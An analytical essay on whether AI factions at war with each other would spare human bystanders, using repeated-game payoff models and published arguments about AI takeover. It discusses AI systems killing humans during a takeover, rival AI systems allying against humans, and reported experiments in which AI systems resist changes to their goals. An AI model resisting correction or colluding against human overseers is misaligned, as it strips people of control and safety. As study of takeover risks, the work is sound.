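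These results differ from those of the repeated games partly because the players had different incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if both cooperate. Payne's games always had a winner and a loser, and the players were fighting over territory and standing, so mutual restraint usually meant that the side already ahead would win. In some scenarios, a player was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Reciprocity can enforce a rule only when both sides prefer a war in which everyone keeps it, and Payne's players had not agreed on any rules. His games are better evidence about how models fight to win than about whether they would keep an agreement about prisoners or cities.

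### What these experiments leave open

A model's answers also vary more than a single experiment suggests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and put every question to each model five times. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Between 8% and 23% of answers favoured a nuclear threat or strike, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models recommended these most often when advising North Korea, even though the rest of the scenario was the same.

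One reason for caution about the North Korean result is that the models learned from human writing, which is full of claims about how particular governments behave, and may have given the answer those claims would suggest. The same concern applies to the repeated games. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most widely discussed problems in social science, so a model that returns cooperation for cooperation may be repeating the standard advice.

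The models in Drinkall's and Payne's studies were also playing human leaders. If a model spared enemy cities, it might have been imitating a president who feared for his own, and if it bombed them, a president who did not. Losing the game did not harm the model itself, so these studies cannot show how an AI system would behave if it had something to lose.

None of the experiments included people who belonged to neither side. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection hurts only the other player, who can respond in the next round. The civilians in Drinkall's simulations lived in nations that could strike back. To test the worry about AI factions more closely, researchers could tell each model that it commands only machines, place a town that belongs to neither side beside the enemy's data centre, and offer the model a choice between a large bomb and a small one. They could then vary whether anyone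 would retaliate on the town's behalf and see whether the model's choice changes.

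## What an AI faction could lose if the rules broke down

Whether fear of retaliation could restrain an AI faction depends on what the faction has to lose. Premise 2 counts only a population that the enemy can harm, and premise 3 assumes that AI factions have no humans of their own. The closest published discussion is *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* by the philosopher Simon Goldstein. He argues that AI systems and humanity would find it hard to limit a war between them because limits in war usually depend on symmetry. When both sides have civilians, each knows what it risks by killing the other's. Humans fighting AI systems might find no AI civilians to spare in exchange for the safety of their own.

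Two AI factions at war would have the symmetry that Goldstein finds missing. Both would need chips and electricity and would keep copies of themselves in storage, so each could respond in kind to an attack on any of these. They might develop laws of war that protected such things and never mentioned humans. A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* compares rival AI groups to the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other, and expects the AI groups to cooperate in taking power from humans despite their own conflicts. Little has been published on what such factions could lose in a war with each other, so most conclusions have to be inferred from the models of reciprocity.

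### What an enemy could reach

A threat to attack something works only if the side making the threat can hit the target and has so far spared it. Threatening to bomb a factory is pointless if bombers already attack it every night.

An AI faction's chips and power stations would be among the things it needed most, since they would do the work of soldiers, officers and factories. A rival would therefore attack them from the first day, and the laws of war would mostly allow it. Because the faction would suffer these losses whether or not it killed any civilians, fear of them would give it no reason to hold back.

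Stored weights are harder to threaten. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A faction could hide copies in many places and would lose very little until the last one was destroyed. If it hid ten copies and the enemy had an independent 80% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of losing all ten would be about 11% (0.8^10). An enemy that could destroy every copy would probably have won already. The threat might matter more at the end of a war, when the losing faction would want to know whether the winner would delete its archive or keep it.

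Territory may mean less to an AI faction than to a state. Human armies sometimes spare farms and homes so that the enemy will spare theirs, but Goldstein doubts that AI systems would have an equivalent. He suggests, among other things, giving AI systems a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could at least stop at a border. This might keep the fighting away from humans, but it would not make a faction fear retaliation for killing them.

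An enemy can damage an AI faction's reputation just by publicising a massacre the faction committed. This matters only if the faction needs the goodwill of outsiders who care about the victims. A human government might stop selling it electricity, but another AI faction might care only whether it kept its contracts.

There is a little evidence that AI systems list some of these things when asked what deserves protection. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafted legal clauses for AI systems. One clause gives each AI an encrypted space that it alone controls, and another forbids "permanent reputation damage" for minor violations while an agent is still learning. The study matches them to human laws on the privacy of the home and the reduced responsibility of minors. The agents had learned from human writing, so they may have been adapting familiar rights. A clause about what AI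 systems are owed is also weak evidence of what they would fight to protect.

### Civilians, prisoners and the wounded

The nearest thing to an AI civilian would be a running copy with no part in the war, such as one that designs bridges. Goldstein doubts that the distinction between civilian and combatant copies would hold, because a general-purpose AI system could join the fighting at any time. Human civilians can become soldiers too, but they usually need months of training. A faction might switch its bridge designer to flying drones within seconds and switch it back before anyone noticed. An enemy that spared the copy would have to trust its rival not to do this.

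An AI faction also has no close counterpart to a wounded soldier. If a robot is damaged, the faction can load that morning's backup into another robot and lose only the machine and a few hours of memories. The faction therefore has little reason to ask the enemy to let a repair crew through, unless robots are scarce.

A human prisoner is missing from his army, and his family wants him back, but an AI faction whose software the enemy has captured still has as many copies as it can run. It would mainly worry that the enemy could run the captured copy thousands of times to see how it responded to different attacks. It would therefore prefer the enemy to destroy that copy, and it might program its machines to erase themselves before capture. The bargain Droege described, in which each side respects the other's detainees, would offer such a faction very little.

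Copying could make retaliation far more frightening to a faction that cared about what happened to each copy. A captor with a single file could run a million copies of a prisoner and mistreat them all, which no human army can do to its captives. Retaliation could be irrelevant to a faction that did not care about each copy. It is unknown whether AI systems capable of fighting a war would care.

In the repeated game, a loss of 6 through harm to a side's own people (*v*) gave a threshold of 0.25 for δ. If two factions each valued their civilian copies that highly, but backups restored 95% of what an attack destroyed, *v* would fall to 0.3 and the threshold would rise to about 0.87. A faction that saw a 15% chance of the war ending within the month would have a δ of at most 0.85, so it would break the rule.

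Even a large *v* of this kind would protect only AI civilians, because the factions would be sparing each other's copies. A rule that covered human bystanders would need another reason to exist.

### The threshold when no one's people are at stake

Suppose two factions are fighting among human towns. A faction that ignores the residents gains 2 each round, because it can flatten a whole district to be sure of destroying the servers in it. Its rival loses 2 in military position, and *v* is 0 because neither faction has lost anyone it values.

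| | B spares humans | B kills humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares humans** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A kills humans** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The threshold derived earlier, *g*/(*l* + *v*), is now 2/2, or 1. No faction can meet it, because δ is below 1 in any war that might end. More patience would not help, because each faction gets 0 whether both spare humans or both kill them. In this table, one faction's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement could leave both better off. A threat to abandon the rule would not deter either side, because neither would be worse off if both abandoned it.

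Morrow's model of states at war leads to the same conclusion. If violations did not make the fighting more harmful to both sides, they would either leave each side's chance of winning unchanged, so that neither cared about the rule, or favour one side, which would then want to fight without the rule.

The result holds only if the factions are no worse off when both kill humans. Even a small loss gives them something to protect. If *v* is 0.5, each faction is worse off by 0.5 per round, and the threshold is 2/2.5, or 0.8. The same would be true if *v* stayed at 0 and *l* rose to 2.5, for example because the towns contained repair shops that both factions used.

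But if a faction loses little in each round of retaliation, the retaliation must last longer to deter it. The next table shows how many rounds would deter a faction when δ is 0.9 and *g* and *l* are both 2.

| *v* | Lowest δ at which permanent retaliation deters | Rounds of retaliation needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | No number is enough |
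| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

A policy of answering every violation with six months of killing would be fragile. If there were a 5% chance each month of an accident that looked deliberate, the factions would spend much of the war retaliating for things neither had intended.

Goldstein uses a different game, the stag hunt, to explain how wars stay limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Neither side gains by escalating alone, so each should hold back even without the threat of punishment if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these payoffs, it must think the enemy is at least 50% likely to hold back. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that enemies gain this confidence from conspicuous limits that both recognise,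 such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

Two AI factions might face a stag hunt over their own data centres. If many of these were in cities, the factions might agree not to attack cities, since both could easily recognise one. This would protect the human residents only by accident. They would lose that protection if the factions moved their data centres out of the cities or found an equally clear limit that didn't cover the residents.

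### Attacks on civilians

The payoffs above assume that killing humans brings a military gain, but often it would not. Although human armies have attacked civilians to frighten a government into surrender, a faction could not frighten its rival by killing people whom the rival did not value. If *g* is zero, nobody needs to enforce the distinction rule. It might therefore hold up fairly well between factions indifferent to humans, because deliberate attacks on bystanders would waste ammunition.

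An AI faction could also harm itself by killing humans it depends on. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI system takes a risk if it kills all humans before it can run its whole supply chain without them. A faction that still needed humans to mine copper or repair transformers would have a selfish reason to spare enough of them to do that work, whatever its enemy did.

Some motives for deliberate killing would remain. Soares, writing about a single AI system that has overpowered humanity, argues that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. An AI faction might have the same worry about human bystanders, who could also help its rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher replying to Soares, thinks weaker AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats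 or because they could not otherwise be sure that humans were harmless. In all these cases the faction sees humans as a danger, so people who stayed out of the war would be safer only if the faction believed they would continue to stay out.

### Incidental harm

Proportionality would probably fail more often. Suppose a rival's data centre stands in a town, which Goldstein thinks may be common. A large bomb has a 90% chance of destroying it and would kill 2,000 residents, while a small bomb has a 70% chance and would kill 20. A faction that places no value on the residents will choose the large bomb unless it is short of large bombs.

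Very little concern for the people killed would change that choice. The large bomb raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and causes 1,980 more deaths, so a faction would choose the small bomb if it valued each life at more than about one ten-thousandth of the data centre. The more valuable the target, the more concern this would take. If destroying the data centre would decide the war, a faction that cared only slightly would probably use the large bomb.

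In a war between AI systems, the main danger to humans may be the race for industrial growth rather than bombs. Christiano estimates that killing humans would give an AI system only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, because Earth is such a small part of what it could eventually use. Keeping the planet habitable might slow its industrial growth by about a month. That delay would matter little to an AI system without rivals, but he argues that for one at war, moving even a couple of days faster might secure a much larger share of all resources. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

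Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, wars between AI factions would be short, leaving less time for such a race or for reciprocity to work.

The proportionality rule would not cover much of this harm, because it governs only attacks. A faction that poisoned a valley with its own chip factories might break other laws, but it would not be attacking anyone. Its rival could respond by building dirtier factories, which would help the rival's war effort and hurt only the humans living nearby.

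### Human captives

Keeping a human prisoner takes a little food and some guarding. Suppose that killing its captives would save an AI faction 0.1 per round, and that its enemy would lose nothing by their deaths. Then *l* and *v* are both zero, and retaliation cannot deter the killing. But because the saving is so small, almost any other reason to keep the captives alive would be enough. If each faction relied on human engineers and would lose 1 per round if the enemy killed those it had captured, the threshold would be only 0.1.

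A faction might also spare captives to use their labour, as Germany began to do with Soviet prisoners in 1942. And if an AI faction had human engineers, its rival could try to win them over by treating captured ones well. These reasons would apply even if the enemy held no captives, but only while human skills were useful.

### Factions with humans of their own

Premise 3 may prove false, depending on how AI factions come about. Goldstein describes several ways AI systems might organise, such as forming mutual protection schemes or very large corporations. They might also win a civil war in a weak state and set up a state of their own. A faction that took over a country would probably rule people, but it might not care if they died.

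To prevent a war between AI and humanity, Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems some political rights within existing states so that they identify with those states. If the AI systems of two such countries later fought each other, both sides would have human cities to lose, and fear of retaliation might restrain them about as well as it restrains governments today.

If only one faction had citizens, its rival could bomb them without fearing the same in return. The faction with citizens would be in humanity's position in Goldstein's war, and would need some other way to punish its enemy.

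Human workers would protect a population less reliably. Killing a rival's power engineers in their homes would distress the rival and also cut the electricity that runs its servers. The workers' usefulness therefore raises *v* for their own faction but also raises *g* for its enemy. Suppose it raises *v* from 0 to 3, and *g* and *l* from 2 to 4. The threshold falls from 1 to 4/7 (about 0.57), so the workers are still safer than bystanders whom nobody needs. Without the rise in *g* and *l*, the threshold would have fallen to 0.4.

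This protection would also end once robots could do the work. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. A faction that valued its workers only for their labour would have less to fear from retaliation each time it automated a job.

An alliance with a human government could expose an AI faction to retaliation indirectly. The enemy could bomb the ally's cities, and the ally might then demand that the faction change its conduct or leave the war. This would work only if the ally were useful enough for the faction to listen, and if it cared about the faction's victims or feared for its own people. Ryan Greenblatt makes a related point in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggesting that AI systems might kill fewer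 people to keep human allies for a transitional period.

A faction might also remain loyal to the humans who founded it. If each faction had a few dozen founders, each could have a strong reason to spare the other's founders and no reason to spare anyone else. The truces on the Western Front also protected only the soldiers who took part in them.

Human bystanders are in a weaker position than any of these groups. They might benefit if they lived among a faction's citizens, so that a weapon could not hit one group without hitting the other. They might also benefit if a faction's citizens disliked seeing strangers killed and had some influence over how it fought.

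### Factions that care a little

A faction might care about human bystanders without ruling or needing them. This changes the threshold more than having citizens does, because a faction that cares about all humans also loses something, *c*, when it kills them itself. It then gains *g* − *c* by violating the rule and loses *l* + *c* when the enemy violates it, so the threshold becomes (*g* − *c*)/(*l* + *c*). If *g* and *l* are both 2, a *c* of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.6. If *c* is 2 or more, the faction spares humans without any threat of retaliation, even if its enemy does not.

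If *c* is only 0.01, the threshold is about 0.99. Both factions would prefer a war in which everyone spared humans, but they would keep such an agreement only if they expected a very long war, about eight years if a round is a month. Without a rival, the same slight concern might have been enough to save humans, because the gain from killing them would have been even smaller.

Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to care even slightly about humans. Christiano argues that human societies would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on aims as varied as protecting the environment and honouring gods that most people doubt exist. He thinks many kinds of AI mind might care as much about the civilisation that built them. Soares thinks that making a very capable AI system care a tiny bit about humans would be almost as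 hard as making it fully share human values.

Greenblatt considers a world in which AI systems have taken power against their developers' intentions. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, but he still expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He thinks a small motivation could prevent deaths from industrial expansion, unless several AI systems were competing in an industrial race and failed to coordinate. It would do much less to prevent killing that helped an AI system win or keep power. A war between AI factions would combine an industrial race with a fight for power, so his reasoning suggests that a small motivation would protect humans least during such a war.

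Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks the middle of this range is unlikely. He argues that humans would resist if industry were making the planet uninhabitable, and that an AI system would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or almost total extinction, and puts only an 8% chance on superintelligent AI killing between 1% and 99% of people. Greenblatt and Levin are both guessing, and neither is estimating deaths in a war between factions. But Levin's point about resistance matters for bystanders, because people who sabotaged a faction's factories to save their land would give it a military reason to kill them.

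Now suppose only one faction cares: A has a *c* of 3 and B is indifferent. A never kills humans, because it would lose 1 each time. B gains 2 by killing them, and A can't retaliate in kind without killing more of the people it wants to protect. B might even threaten a town to make A withdraw from a battle elsewhere, which is the kind of hostage-holding Keohane discussed.

B could also put its servers in towns, knowing that A would hesitate to bomb them there. International law forbids using civilians as shields, but the practice would at least give B a reason to keep the residents alive and stop them from leaving.

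## Other ways to make AI factions spare humans

A side with moral qualms about killing humans is at a disadvantage in war unless its enemy shares them or has some other reason to hold back. Human armies have held back for other reasons, as NATO did in the Kosovo war. The table lists the motives that restrained human armies and what might replace them in an AI faction.

| Motive | Closest equivalent in an AI faction | Main doubt |
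|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Humans who work for a faction that treats them well and sabotage one that does not | It ends when the faction neither needs humans nor fears them |
| Domestic politics | Members or human citizens who object to the killing and can change the faction's decisions | A faction made up of copies of one system may have no dissenters |
| Outside approval | Neutral powers, human or AI, that refuse to deal with killers | The neutral powers may not care about the victims |
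| Discipline and training | Software that carries out the faction's policy the same way every time | It would carry out a policy of killing just as faithfully |
| Internalised norms | Values or rules that developers instil before the war | They may not survive the war |

Discipline should carry over best to AI factions. An AI faction would have no exhausted soldiers shooting prisoners against orders and no comrades covering for them, although a software fault might appear in every machine at once. But discipline only carries out a policy, so the faction still needs a reason to choose restraint. One of the other motives might provide that reason, or the safety of humans could be tied to something the factions already want to protect.

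### Pooling two rules

Suppose two factions are fighting among towns that hold a few useful workers, so each loses a little (*v* = 0.5) when its rival doesn't spare the residents. If *g* and *l* are both 2, the threshold δ for a rule sparing humans is 0.8. The factions also value their stored copies. A rule sparing those has the same *g* and *l* but a *v* of 6, so its threshold is 0.25. Factions with a δ of 0.5 would therefore spare each other's copies but not the humans.

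Now suppose the factions agree that breaking either rule ends both. A faction that breaks one may as well break the other in the same round, gaining 4 instead of 2. Its losses also add up to 10.5 (2.5 from the human rule and 8 from the copies rule). The threshold for the pooled agreement is 4/10.5, or about 0.38, so factions with a δ of 0.5 now keep both rules.

Pooling works here because the penalty for breaking the copies rule is larger than it needs to be. At a δ of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one. A faction that broke only the copies rule would gain 2 now and lose 6 later, ending up 4 worse off. One that broke only the human rule would gain 2 and lose 0.5, ending up 1.5 better off. The surplus of 4 on the copies rule more than covers the shortfall of 1.5 on the human rule. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this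 as "reallocating slack enforcement power".

Linkage can do more than this if the issues are substitutes, and less if they are complements. Human engineers and stored copies might be either. If engineers could rebuild a faction that had lost its copies, and copies could rebuild one that had lost its engineers, losing both at once would be far worse than the sum of the separate losses, and the pooled threat would be stronger than the arithmetic above implies. If the engineers were useful only for maintaining the copies, a faction that had lost its copies would lose little more by losing its engineers too, and the threat would be weaker.

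Pooling also puts the stronger rule at risk. Factions with a δ of 0.3 would obey a separate copies rule but break the pooled agreement, so they would lose the protection they had. Accidents are also more likely to end a pooled agreement. With a 5% chance each month of an accident that looks deliberate, a single rule backed by permanent retaliation had a 29% chance of surviving two years. If each of two pooled rules carries that risk, the chance falls to about 9%.

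Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, give some reason to think that linking rules can work even when each side sees the other's conduct imperfectly. They studied two players who deal with each other in several markets at once, and found a strategy that earns more per market than a single market would allow. But the strategy needs enough markets, and two pooled rules may be too few.

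If the humans are of no use to either faction, *v* is 0 and the human rule cannot be enforced on its own. The pooled threshold barely changes, from 0.38 to 0.4, so patient factions would still keep the rule if it were in the agreement. But neither faction would have a reason to include it, because they would gain nothing and the threshold for protecting their copies would rise from 0.25 to 0.4.

The same indifference would weaken the threat once the war had begun. If B flattened a town, A could end the copies rule, but that would expose its own archives to attack. It could instead stop sparing towns itself, which would restore the military balance, and it would lose nothing by doing so. Human armies seem to prefer to respond in kind, since Morrow found little sign that they regularly answer a violation of one rule by breaking another. Linking issues has a better record when both sides want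 a deal. One statistical study found that in military alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely and the resulting alliances more credible.

Goldstein revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard that might make linked threats easier to believe. Each side would publish a "price list" before the fighting, matching each act of war to a specific loss. In a war between AI and humanity, the list might pair each human city with a cluster of computers. Two AI factions could pair each town with one of the enemy's archives. A faction that destroyed a town would then lose one archive, and the rest of the copies rule would stay in force. But a faction would have to care enough about the town to destroy the archive in return, or someone else would have to do it.

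### Humans with bargaining power

Humans have the clearest reason to want the rule, and some of them might be able to punish violations. Suppose a faction buys goods from human firms that are worth 3 to it each round, and the firms will stop selling from the next round if it kills bystanders. If it kills them, it gains 2 each round but loses 3 in every round after the first, so it holds back if its δ is at least 2/3, even if the rival faction does nothing. If the rival also retaliates, the threshold falls to 0.4. The firms' threat can work even though no faction in the war treats harm to bystanders as harm to itself.

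Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade of this sort could restrain even very capable AI systems. Their paper is about conflict between AI systems and humans, not wars among AI factions. Under present law, an AI company may shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would expect this and try to stop it, and the humans would expect that resistance. Each side then does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace.

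Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a side that succeeded in breaking it would leave nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new medicine. In one of their examples, a buyer and a seller who cannot trust each other make no deal and each get a payoff of 1, but with an enforceable contract they trade and each get 3. They argue that, over many years, such gains would be worth more to both sides than anything they could seize in a war.

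Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to sell once AI systems do everything better, because of what economists call comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system might likewise hire humans for work it could do better itself, if doing the work would use up something it needs for more valuable tasks.

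Whether this holds depends on what is scarce. Suppose repairing a server takes a robot 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity and an hour on an advanced chip, while a human repairer needs no chip but uses 20 kilowatt-hours in food, heating and transport. A faction short of chips would hire the human, but one short of electricity would use the robot and want the human's electricity too. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of electricity would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

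They are fairly hopeful that AI systems would still have reason to trade with humans. A very capable system might get plenty of energy by building fusion reactors but then run short of chips, and the better it was at its most valuable work, the more it would lose by doing anything else. In their view, the incentive to trade disappears only for a system that could defeat humans using almost no resources, or that had no scarce resource to save by trading.

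War makes trade less likely to protect humans. Rival factions would bomb each other's power stations from the start, so a faction that hired humans in peacetime might soon be competing with them for electricity. Each faction would also care about what its enemy gained from trade. If the same human factories were worth 3 a round to faction A and 5 to faction B, A might destroy them because B would lose 2 more per round than A. A human supplier would be safer if both factions depended on it about equally, or if neither could reach it.

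Humans can also bargain with the damage they could do. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to end up with 40% of the resources, so a peace deal could divide between them the 20% that the war would destroy. The more damage they expect from a war, the more they can share by avoiding it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems much more than humans. Even an unreliable off switch would make attacking humans riskier.

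If two AI factions were at war, stopping all chip production would punish the faction that had spared humans along with the one that had killed them, and might leave the balance of power between them unchanged. Threatening to do so could still help if it gave the innocent faction a reason to restrain its rival. A threat to cut off only the violator's electricity would be more precise, if humans still controlled the grid.

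These threats depend on both sides having similar views of their chances of winning. Suppose an AI faction thinks it has a 99% chance of beating the humans, who think their chance is 50%. If the war would destroy a fifth of everything, the faction would refuse less than 79% of the total and the humans would refuse less than 40%, so no division would satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

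Armed humans would also attract attacks. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and a faction might destroy a human arsenal or chip-sabotage system for the same reason. People living nearby would be in more danger than if there were no weapons there. Bystanders elsewhere would benefit only if the humans with power were willing to use it for them. A government that owned valuable factories might well keep trading with a faction that had killed people in a poorer country.

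Opinions on these arguments differ widely. One participant in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* finds it understandable to expect AI systems to compromise with humans, because many social scientists think the losses from war usually outweigh the gains. A worry raised in the same discussion is that a powerful, unified agent that didn't care about others' welfare would probably try to take control. Each view may be right about a different period, since humans could probably punish AI factions most effectively early on, while the factions still relied on human industry.

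### Other AI powers

Bystanders with nothing to sell might still be protected if neutral AI powers refused to deal with factions that killed them. A neutral power might do this because it had human citizens of its own or cared a little about humans. Even a power indifferent to humans could have a reason to refuse if every AI power had signed a treaty protecting them before the war. A faction that broke the treaty would have shown that it did not keep its agreements, and its trading partners might worry about their own contracts.

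Neutral powers would also need to know who was responsible. Ali and Miller (2020), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, studied when traders who rely on one another to identify cheats will report truthfully. If both parties to a deal are tempted to cheat, they have an incentive to be truthful only when the volume of trade is low, but this limit disappears if only one is tempted. Two AI factions that both gained by ignoring human life would be more like the case where both are tempted, and a neutral power would have little reason to believe either one's accusations. Survivors' reports might help if the neutral power could tell them from forgeries.

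A violator could also bribe the powers that were supposed to punish it. Suppose that trade between a violator and a neutral power is worth 3 a round to the violator and 1 to the neutral power. The violator could offer the neutral power almost all of its 3 to keep trading. By refusing, the neutral power would lose both the bribe and its own 1, so it would refuse only if punishing the violator was worth about 4 to it. Most theories of repeated games require only that no single player would gain by breaking an agreement. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) also considers groups that break one together, and identifies settings in which this leaves little or no room for cooperation. An embargo would be most reliable if a power that was hard to bribe controlled something that every faction needed.

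*The Polarity Problem* nonetheless argues that humans are less likely to lose all their power when no single superintelligence dominates. Rivals might compete for human support, for instance, and each might fear what the others would do if it seized too much power. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against plans to play AI systems off against each other, because systems with different goals might still prefer to remove humans from the contest first and settle their differences afterwards.

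Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions across multiple games*, show how such an alliance could hold together. They model teams that can cooperate in ways that help society and in ways that harm it. Police officers who protect each other in dangerous situations may also hide each other's misconduct, because an officer who reports a partner's bribe may get no help in the next gunfight. Under some conditions, a team will cooperate usefully only if it also cooperates harmfully. Linking different kinds of cooperation could protect humans, but it might also help AI powers enforce a pact to divide up human land. If they respected each other's archives and contracts, any power that broke the pact would risk losing the others' cooperation on everything else.

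Bendor and colleagues suggest moving people between teams often enough to prevent harmful cooperation without destroying the useful kind. Nobody could do that to AI powers. They also mention rewards for whistleblowers, which give people more reason to abandon harmful cooperation without affecting the useful kind. Human governments could try something similar, such as offering electricity or chips to the first AI power that left a pact against them.

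Goldstein suggests designing AI systems in many different ways, so that they think differently and find it hard to coordinate against humans. This might work, but the same differences would make it harder for neutral AI powers to organise an embargo on a faction that killed humans.

### Promises that an enemy can check

Faster detection would help when both factions would prefer to spare humans but neither could be sure that the other was doing so. Suppose *v* is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.8. Suppose also that a violation takes a month to discover, so a round lasts a month, and that δ for that round is 0.6. The factions would not keep the rule, because δ is below the threshold. If inspectors could expose violations within a week, a round would last a week and δ would be about 0.88, the fourth root of 0.6. The gains and losses in each round would shrink in proportion, so the threshold would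 still be 0.8 and the factions would keep the rule. If *v* were 0, the threshold would be 1 and no amount of inspection would help.

AI factions might be able to check each other's intentions in ways that governments cannot. A faction could in principle let its rival examine the program that chooses its targets and test a copy of it on thousands of simulated towns, whereas a minister cannot show the enemy what he is thinking. Salib and Goldstein propose a milder arrangement for peacetime, in which the law could require AI systems to record how they use their computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights. They would also deny AI systems a general right to privacy, because secrecy would let the systems develop dangerous abilities unseen and make it harder for humans to judge their strength.

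Reading a rival's program may not reveal much about how the rival will fight. Goldstein notes that AI systems learn their strategies in training rather than from a programmer's explicit instructions, and that they often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those they trained on. A targeting program might spare every simulated town and still bomb a real one that looked different. A faction could also show its rival one program and load another an hour later, unless its weapons had locks that the rival trusted to prevent the switch.

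Openness would also give away military secrets, since a rival that could test the program could look for ways to fool it. Goldstein argues that bargains are harder to reach when they themselves change the balance of power. In the 1967 war over the Golan Heights, for example, whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive advantage, which made compromise difficult. He applies the same reasoning to off switches, because an AI system that accepts one becomes weaker. A faction that opened its targeting program to an enemy would also become weaker, and its promise about civilians might not be worth that to either side.

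Physical commitments would be easier to check. A rival can see from orbit whether a faction has built its data centres away from towns and which towns it has bombed. Factions could also agree to use only small warheads near homes, since rivals could judge warhead size from the craters. But a faction that reliably refused to bomb towns would give its enemy a safe place to hide servers, so it would want the enemy to promise not to put them there. Large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, but a few machines in a basement would be much harder to find.

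Even perfect inspection shows only what a faction is doing now. Goldstein argues that AI systems may improve suddenly, and that a side that expects its rival to become much stronger has reason to attack before that happens. A faction that expected to be far stronger within a year might also keep an agreement about human towns only until it no longer feared retaliation.

### Restraint instilled before the war

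Developers could try to make AI systems that spare humans whatever the enemy does. Salib and Goldstein compare their own proposal with one by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who would train AI systems to want to obey the law even without the threat of a penalty. In the earlier model, this means making *c*, a faction's own loss from killing humans, at least as large as *g*, so that the faction spares them without any agreement.

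An AI system that cared about humans might keep caring, because it would expect them to be worse off if it stopped and so would have a reason to resist any change to that value. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing AI systems resist attempts to change their goals. A machine would also not feel the fatigue or anger that weakens human norms, and every copy could have the same standards. Concern for humans is the strongest reason for hope about a war between AI factions, because it does not depend on humans having anything to offer.

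However, a faction with scruples might lose to one without them. Suppose that war is a series of battles, as Morrow describes it, and that the first of two equal factions to get ten battles ahead wins. If sparing humans lowers one faction's chance of winning each battle from 50% to 45%, its chance of winning the war falls to about 12%. If sparing humans lowers its chance in each battle only to 49%, it still has about a 40% chance of winning the war. A small disadvantage in each battle matters much less in a shorter war. If a faction needs to get only three battles ahead, one with a 45% chance in each battle wins the war about 35% of the time.

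A ban on deliberately killing bystanders would hinder a faction very little, but proportionality would hinder it much more if it meant giving up attacks on data centres in towns, so competition would give factions more reason to abandon that rule. A faction with scruples might also benefit from them, for example by getting help from human workers and allies who feared its rival.

An AI faction that cared about humans might still kill some of them. Suppose faction A cared deeply about humans and believed that faction B would kill all of them if it won. A might then flatten a town to win the war and save everyone else. A fixed rule against such attacks would prevent this, but it could also make A lose to the more dangerous faction. Developers would have to choose between such a rule and a value that allows terrible exceptions.

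They would also have to make it work in conditions they could not test. Goldstein warns that a goal may fit its designers' intentions during training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A system could learn to protect people in peacetime without learning how to weigh their lives against winning a battle. Cooperation in present models rose or fell sharply between successive versions from the same company, which shows how unstable such dispositions can be. A faction that rebuilt its software every few weeks to keep up with an enemy might unintentionally lose its concern for humans.

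If one developer left out these values, its systems would have the advantage in a war, which could undo much of the benefit of other developers including them. Governments might be able to require every developer to include them, but only while governments still controlled the companies and the chips. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AI systems legal rights early for a related reason. An AI system that is still weak cannot force humans to keep their promises, so a promise that humans keep anyway is better evidence that they will cooperate later.
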